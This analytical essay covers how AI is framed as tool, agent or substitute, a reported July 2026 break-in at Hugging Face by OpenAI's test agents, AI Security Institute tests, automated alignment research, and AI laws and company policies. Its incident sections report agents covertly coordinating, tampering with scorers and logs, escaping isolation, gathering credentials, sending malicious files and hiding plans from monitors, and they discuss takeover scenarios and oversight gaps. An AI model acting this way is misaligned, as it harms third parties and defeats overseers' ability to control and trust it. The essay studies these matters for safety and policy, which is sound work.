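If the danger comes from pursuing goals, developers could build systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought a far more intelligent tool could work the same way. It would calculate which action scores best on some measure, explain the likely effects and alternatives, and leave the decision to a person.

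The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave two replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). First, agents are worth more to their users, because having a person approve every step slows the system down. Second, agents learn and reason better, because choosing which data to collect or which calculation to run next is a kind of action. Later developments support the first reply. Companies now sell agents widely. At the software company whose pull requests He and colleagues counted, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and a tool is hardly safer than an agent if its user accepts every plan.

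In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested a different design, a large collection of AI services that each have a limited task and budget. One might translate a contract, another check the translation, and others develop new services. Together they could do everything a general agent could, although none of them would pursue a long-term goal in the world. These services could replace human workers almost completely without being a rival agent, so describing AI as a substitute for people doesn't commit anyone to describing it as a rival.

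*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The Scientist AI would also check agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Setting the limit is difficult when there are many agents. If the limit is one in a million per action, 70,000 permitted actions could still have up to a 7 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The estimates would also have to be right about actions that no agent had tried before.

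### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet.

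Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95 per cent of the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another through a software store they all used. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

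Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without breaking into the program. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answer. So they tried to tamper with the scorer and with the records of their own actions, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

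Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators read samples of it. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others noted that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all continued. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how people missed what was happening. One team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the staff who dealt with it didn't realize what the board meant. They rebuilt the store that held the messages, which erased them, and testing resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI had software for monitoring models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests.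 OpenAI later ran the software on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The number of agents made a large difference. If each of 1,200 isolated agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, any single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the successful agent posts its method on a shared board, all the others can use it. Speed also mattered. Within hours of one agent's discovery, hundreds had dropped other work to join the attack.

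### The AI Security Institute's tests

At the end of the same month, agents did similar things on a much smaller scale in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute reported in August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some agents sent malicious files to real people, and the institute called one sequence its clearest example yet of an agent, without specific instruction, showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

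| | Hugging Face | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 700 agents in the attack | 10 of 122 runs |
| Access | Agents got round the barriers to the internet | The institute had switched internet access on |
| Assigned goal | Break into test programs, often by an impossible route | Solve a cybersecurity challenge |
| Supervision | Monitoring software not running | Incident contained about an hour after discovery |
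| Outcome | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data | No known harm |

In both cases, the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' systems have, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often an ordinary user's agent would behave this way.

### Which descriptions fit the incidents

Gradual disempowerment is a claim about whole societies over many years, so two security incidents in one month provide little evidence for or against it. The other descriptions lead to more definite expectations.

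Bostrom's argument fits the agents' search for resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, which became more common during the run. This training is a plausible but unproven source of the wrong goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which Wijk's team had no mandate to do.

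Other details fit Bostrom's argument less well. A machine that protects itself to reach its own goal shouldn't volunteer to fail, yet agents ruined their own chances in experiments that would only help others. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person. Bostrom's defenders could answer that an agent can sensibly sacrifice its own run if its goal is the group's success. But here goals spread from one agent to another, which the picture of a single machine with a fixed goal leaves out.

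Cotra (2026) gives a more alarming reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that a later group of agents could keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, draw in newer models and eventually control the company's research. The growth in scale and coordination supports her concern, but "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. A commenter on her essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since hiding information can simply help a system complete its task. This is close to Bostrom's argument, which does not require the machine to have any motive beyond completing its task.

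In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the conduct in the institute's tests "genie behavior". In stories, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the wisher. The comparison fits the Hugging Face agents badly. They were told to use only the specified weakness, so they violated the wording of their instructions as well as the intent.

Microsoft is right that harm doesn't require malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The surrounding system also mattered, which fits the extension view well. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. But the agents did much more than continue patterns in text, because they were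 looking for gaps in the safeguards that system safety relies on. OpenAI decided that it needed better alignment training as well as stronger barriers.

The research model had no customers, so the slow pace at which firms adopt AI did not protect Hugging Face. This fact is the hardest to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, which offers the reassurance that slow adoption leaves time to respond to risks. But the incident supports the precautions they recommend, limited access and constant monitoring, which OpenAI had neglected and later strengthened.

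The break-in is also a warning for Drexler's design. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, limited budgets and no permission to communicate, but they worked together anyway. Drexler argued that designers can prevent collusion by using systems that differ in their training, information and roles, whereas about 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one model. His proposal would need both that variety and barriers that keep the agents from working together. Karnofsky's tools would not have attacked anyone unless a person had carried out their advice, but a company cannot find out what agents can do by testing tools instead.

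### Using AI to do safety research

People could not follow 1,200 agents as they worked. Some researchers hope that AI can take over some of the work of making AI safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including agreeing with a user's false belief, making claims that a source doesn't support, and following instructions hidden in a document.

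Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a model for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate program for testing. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these figures, which penalizes a method that does little for any one benchmark. A method that closes 60, 60 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 43 per cent but a geometric mean of 33 per cent. The program disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

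For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised an unfinished version of Opus 4.8's score in an automated safety audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

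Chen and his co-authors also gave 28 people with experience of safety research up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Chen and his co-authors don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high.

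In the result sense, the agents were substitutes for one part of a researcher's job. People chose the faults and the benchmarks, and without a benchmark the agents would have had nothing to improve. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues show how differently such agents can perform when nobody defines success in advance.

AI also did much of the checking. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran, and another monitor compared the code with the short paper. After the runs, Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the 2.4 per cent includes only cheating that the monitors caught. A checker that is a copy of the worker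 may share its blind spots. The hidden benchmark is better protection, because it doesn't depend on Opus 4.8's judgement and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing it.

The investigators at OpenAI faced the same difficulty. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It produced more than a thousand pages and made errors they didn't notice for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no human team could have read so much in six days.

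People can still measure how much an AI checker misses, for example by planting 100 known cases of cheating among the records and counting how many it reports. If it reported 80, the 39 confirmed cases would suggest a true total of about 49, provided the planted cases were as hard to spot as the real ones.

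## How laws, company rules and the public describe AI

People who disagree about the risks of AI often start from different descriptions of it. Those descriptions might also change what people fear or which laws they support. Lawmakers and companies have to describe AI in their rules, and their wording determines which systems the rules cover.

### The metaphors people choose

Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 what AI is like (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They sorted most of the answers into 20 metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), followed by a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent). Only 0.5 per cent called AI a thief, often because it copies other people's work or takes their jobs. Most of the metaphors leave open whether AI is a substitute. Someone who calls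 AI an assistant, for example, may mean that it helps with her own work or that it replaces a secretary.

The share of metaphors that made AI sound human grew by 34 per cent over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher or a friend and less often to a computer.

People's metaphors were also related to their trust in AI. Demographic differences and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and measures of how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised this to 21 per cent. Friendly metaphors may lead people to trust AI, or people who already trust it may choose friendlier metaphors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. They also didn't ask about regulation.

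Surveys that ask about regulation also can't show that the way AI is described affects support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), one of the best predictors of support for legal rules was whether people thought existing EU regulation went far enough. Neither survey varied the description of AI between respondents.

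### Experiments that change the description

Experiments on crime metaphors give some reason to expect an effect. In those cited by Cheng and colleagues, people who read about crime described as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it described as a "beast". But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor when they repeated this kind of experiment in 2014.

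*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test for AI with 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some texts used human-like language, for example that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer version of that sentence referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

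On 12 of 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace experts, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the effects of the two versions. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

The other 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. A single reading can therefore change opinions, so the lack of difference between the other texts is more informative. The change in confidence is less certain, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. Their experiment can't rule out a gradual effect from years of headlines, and it didn't measure support for regulation.

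In the first experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), 254 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. One group read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the other read that it could do neither. The first group rated AI as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for bans on advanced AI was about a quarter of a point higher, which could easily be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with a rise of 0.7 points.

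In a second experiment, support for bans rose by about 0.6 points when Corion was described as able to feel, but the effect was inconsistent across Pauketat and colleagues' experiments. Calling AI autonomous may therefore alarm people without persuading them to support a ban.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* reports the description closest to "substitute". In its survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, respondents tended to think that AI replaces jobs rather than creates them. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy, even after adjustment for political views and other differences. The survey alone doesn't show that this belief reduces satisfaction, because people who are unhappy with their government may also expect the worst from AI, but the paper also reports preregistered experiments on the question. Satisfaction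 with democracy is not a measure of support for regulation, since a dissatisfied voter may want strict rules for AI or may distrust the politicians who would write them.

None of these experiments was the most direct test, which would describe AI as a substitute to some people and as an aid to others, then ask both groups about regulation.

The way a task is divided can also change whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which either a person or an AI gave instructions and the other carried out a hack. When the instructions left the hacker moderate freedom, participants put more blame on the hacker, whether human or AI. People who deploy an agent could therefore escape blame more easily, even if the law holds them responsible.

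### What experts disagree about

Most arguments between experts about AI risk seem to be about what will happen rather than how to describe AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. They used the models to break each argument into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, then to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other and separate basic disagreements from those that followed from them.

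In arguments about jobs, 48 per cent of the basic disagreements were about forecasts and 38 per cent about causes. Only 7.5 per cent were about present facts, although facts made up about a third of the premises. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both think AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. They could agree that AI is a substitute for labour and still want different policies.

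People arguing about AI companions disagreed mainly about whether they augment human relationships or substitute for them. Optimists say chatbots relieve loneliness where people lack human company, while pessimists say they displace friends and partners. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, claims that conversation with AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but values human contact more, so better measurements of loneliness couldn't settle their disagreement.

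Podcast guests are an unusual group, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments. But few of the arguments were about companions, and Koçak and colleagues can't rule out that values and definitions seemed to matter more there by chance.

### Laws about human-like machines and automated decisions

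In 2018 the US Congress defined AI in law partly by its likeness to people. Section 238(g) of the defence act for 2019 lists five kinds of system, any of which counts as AI. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces most of the list, including systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems designed to act rationally. Russell and Norvig's table has similar categories.

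According to Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019), the list also covers a system that works in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from data. So a system that learns from data counts even if a person checks everything it does. The definition at first applied only to section 238, which organized the Defense Department's own work on AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) explains. In 2020 Executive Order 13960 adopted it for federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security. The White House budget office has since used it in its own rules for agencies, so its breadth affects which systems those rules cover. Congress's later definition, from 2020, describes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set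 by people, and doesn't compare the machines with people.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats some decisions differently if a machine has taken them over. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorize.

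A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every loan refusal. Guidance from European regulators partly prevents this by requiring that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when a person formally makes the lending decision later.

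The EU's AI Act normally treats AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. One exemption covers systems that look for departures from earlier decisions and are "not meant to replace or influence" a finished human assessment without proper human review. For example, a school could use AI to check whether a teacher's marks differ from her usual pattern. Another exemption covers preparatory work, such as translating documents for someone who will then assess them. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will do a job.

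The exemptions depend on what a system's developer intends. A school might buy the checking tool, let it mark the essays and ask the teacher only to confirm the marks. The tool would then have replaced the teacher's assessment, although its developer didn't intend that. Under the Act, a school that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's legal duties, but someone has to notice that the purpose has changed.

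California's legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", at the end of August 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). If an employer relied primarily but not solely on such a system, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). Workers would have a right to know that the employer had used AI and could ask for the data behind the decision. McNerney, who wrote the bill, defended it in his office's press release by saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

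Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. He complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

California's privacy regulations use the idea of a substitute directly. From January 2027, they will require larger businesses to tell people about technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in matters such as hiring. A human reviewer counts as involved in the decision only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

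### Laws about scale and capability

The EU's AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models without comparing them with people. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

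Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold, though the two models would probably have almost the same abilities.

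This threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a model can do more if it gets more computing power while people use it. The Act therefore allows the Commission to add models below the threshold, and developers can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

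California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. This could be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder or theft "if committed by a human". Like SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 bases its rules on risk and scale rather than on whether AI replaces people.

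SB 53 combines both approaches. It uses scale to determine which developers it covers, and defines the harm they have to prevent partly by the absence of human oversight.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This applies to any high-risk system, whether it replaces a person or only advises one. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which matters because people given AI advice often accept its mistakes.

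A separate article of the Act requires organizations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

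### What AI companies promise to watch for

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes close to defining the company's goal as a substitute for people. It describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If another safety-conscious project is close to building such a system first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

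It would be hard to tell when a system had met this definition, because the charter doesn't specify whether "most" work refers to the number of tasks or to their value. If AI outperformed people at 70 per cent of all kinds of task, but those tasks accounted for only 40 per cent of wages, it would meet the definition by the first measure and not the second. Time horizons wouldn't resolve this either, because they mainly cover software tasks.

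In 2025, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was whether AI could do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely. In the 2026 version, the threshold is instead whether AI could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The two tests can give different results. If AI did 40 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast, which is too slow for the new threshold. A tool that helped every researcher work twice as fast could meet it without replacing anyone. The speed test suits a risk that comes from progress outpacing safeguards better, but it is hard to apply because Anthropic has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

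In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines the Critical level for cybersecurity by the damage a model could do. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. At the level below, High, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

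### The Vatican's objection

*Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis, rejects the idea that AI is a substitute for human intelligence. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, emotions and relationships and seeks the truth. It says AI can only perform tasks, and is better understood as a product of human intelligence than as an artificial form of it. The document warns that equating the two leads people to value one another for the work they can do.

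*Antiqua et nova* warns that AI could displace workers, leave others with less skilled work, and replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them. It therefore accepts that AI can be a substitute for human labour, though it rejects the description of AI as a substitute for human intelligence as a whole. It concludes that AI should assist human judgement and not replace it.

The claim about human worth doesn't require religious belief. A newborn can't work, but few people would say she matters less than a working adult. If worth doesn't depend on ability, a machine that outperforms people at every task wouldn't lower human worth. The claim that AI can't truly understand is more controversial, and a functionalist would reject it.

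### A signed hiring decision and a thousand agents

Suppose a retailer with shops in Spain and California uses AI to score 1,000 job applications, and a manager signs every decision. She spends 20 seconds on each, or about five and a half hours. Reading each application for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

Suppose an AI developer in California runs 1,000 copies of an unreleased model as agents in an internal security test. Nobody is watching them, and they start to attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

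| Rule | Hiring system | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| US definition, section 238(g) | Counts as AI, but puts no duty on the retailer | Count as AI, but put no duty on the developer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Depends on whether the manager really decides | Doesn't apply |
| EU high-risk rules, including Article 14 | Apply from December 2027 | Don't apply |
| California's privacy regulations | From January 2027, depend on the manager's review | Don't apply |
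| SB 947 | Doesn't cover hiring | Doesn't apply |
| EU computing threshold | Affects only the developer of a large underlying model | Mostly misses testing before release |
| California's frontier law, SB 53 | Doesn't apply to the retailer | Covers a large developer's internal use |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Irrelevant | Requires safeguards only if the model reaches the level |

The EU's high-risk rules are the most certain to cover the hiring system. They will apply despite the manager's signature, because the system profiles applicants by scoring them. Whether Article 22 and California's privacy regulations apply depends largely on what she does in those 20 seconds. If she agrees with the system 98 per cent of the time, it may be very accurate, or she may be approving its decisions without thinking. An inspector could tell which by inserting applications with deliberately wrong scores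 and counting how many she corrects.

The computing threshold is a poor guide to this kind of harm. A small model trained with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations can unfairly reject good applicants, and a regulator who looked only at large models would miss the harm.

The law leaves different gaps for the agents. Nobody oversees them, but Article 14 doesn't apply because an internal security test isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. Article 22 doesn't apply because the agents aren't making decisions about individuals. The systemic-risk duties would apply if the agents were copies of a large model already on the European market, but the Act generally excludes research and testing before release.

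SB 53 fits this case best. It requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. But a plan doesn't prevent an attack, and one that caused no injuries and little damage might not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI's framework might not have required extra protection either. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI didn't place any model at that level until about seven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

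None of these thresholds depends on how many copies of a model run at once. The EU's computing threshold is the same for one agent as for a thousand, because it is based on the number of operations used in training. A rule aimed at large groups of agents would have to account for how many are running, whether they can communicate, what they can access and whether anyone is monitoring them.
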